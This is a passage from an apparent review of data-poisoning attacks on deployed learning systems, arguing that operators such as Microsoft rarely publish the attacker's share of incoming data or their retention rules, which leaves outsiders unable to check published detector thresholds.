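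None of the operators above published the attacker's share of arrivals, ν, on which most of the proofs depend. Microsoft gave the number of crafted files but not the total number of files that arrived in the same period, and Bursztein gave neither. Without both numbers, readers cannot tell whether a real attack came near the 5% or 15% at which Kloft and Laskov's detector begins to fail.

Operators also rarely publish their retention rules. Microsoft's slides mention recency weighting, which is about as specific as these accounts get. Operators may have good reasons for secrecy, since Bursztein advises giving attackers as little information as possible when they probe a system. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a rule works, and an attacker may be able to infer the rule anyway, as the researchers did with Wikipedia's copying schedule.
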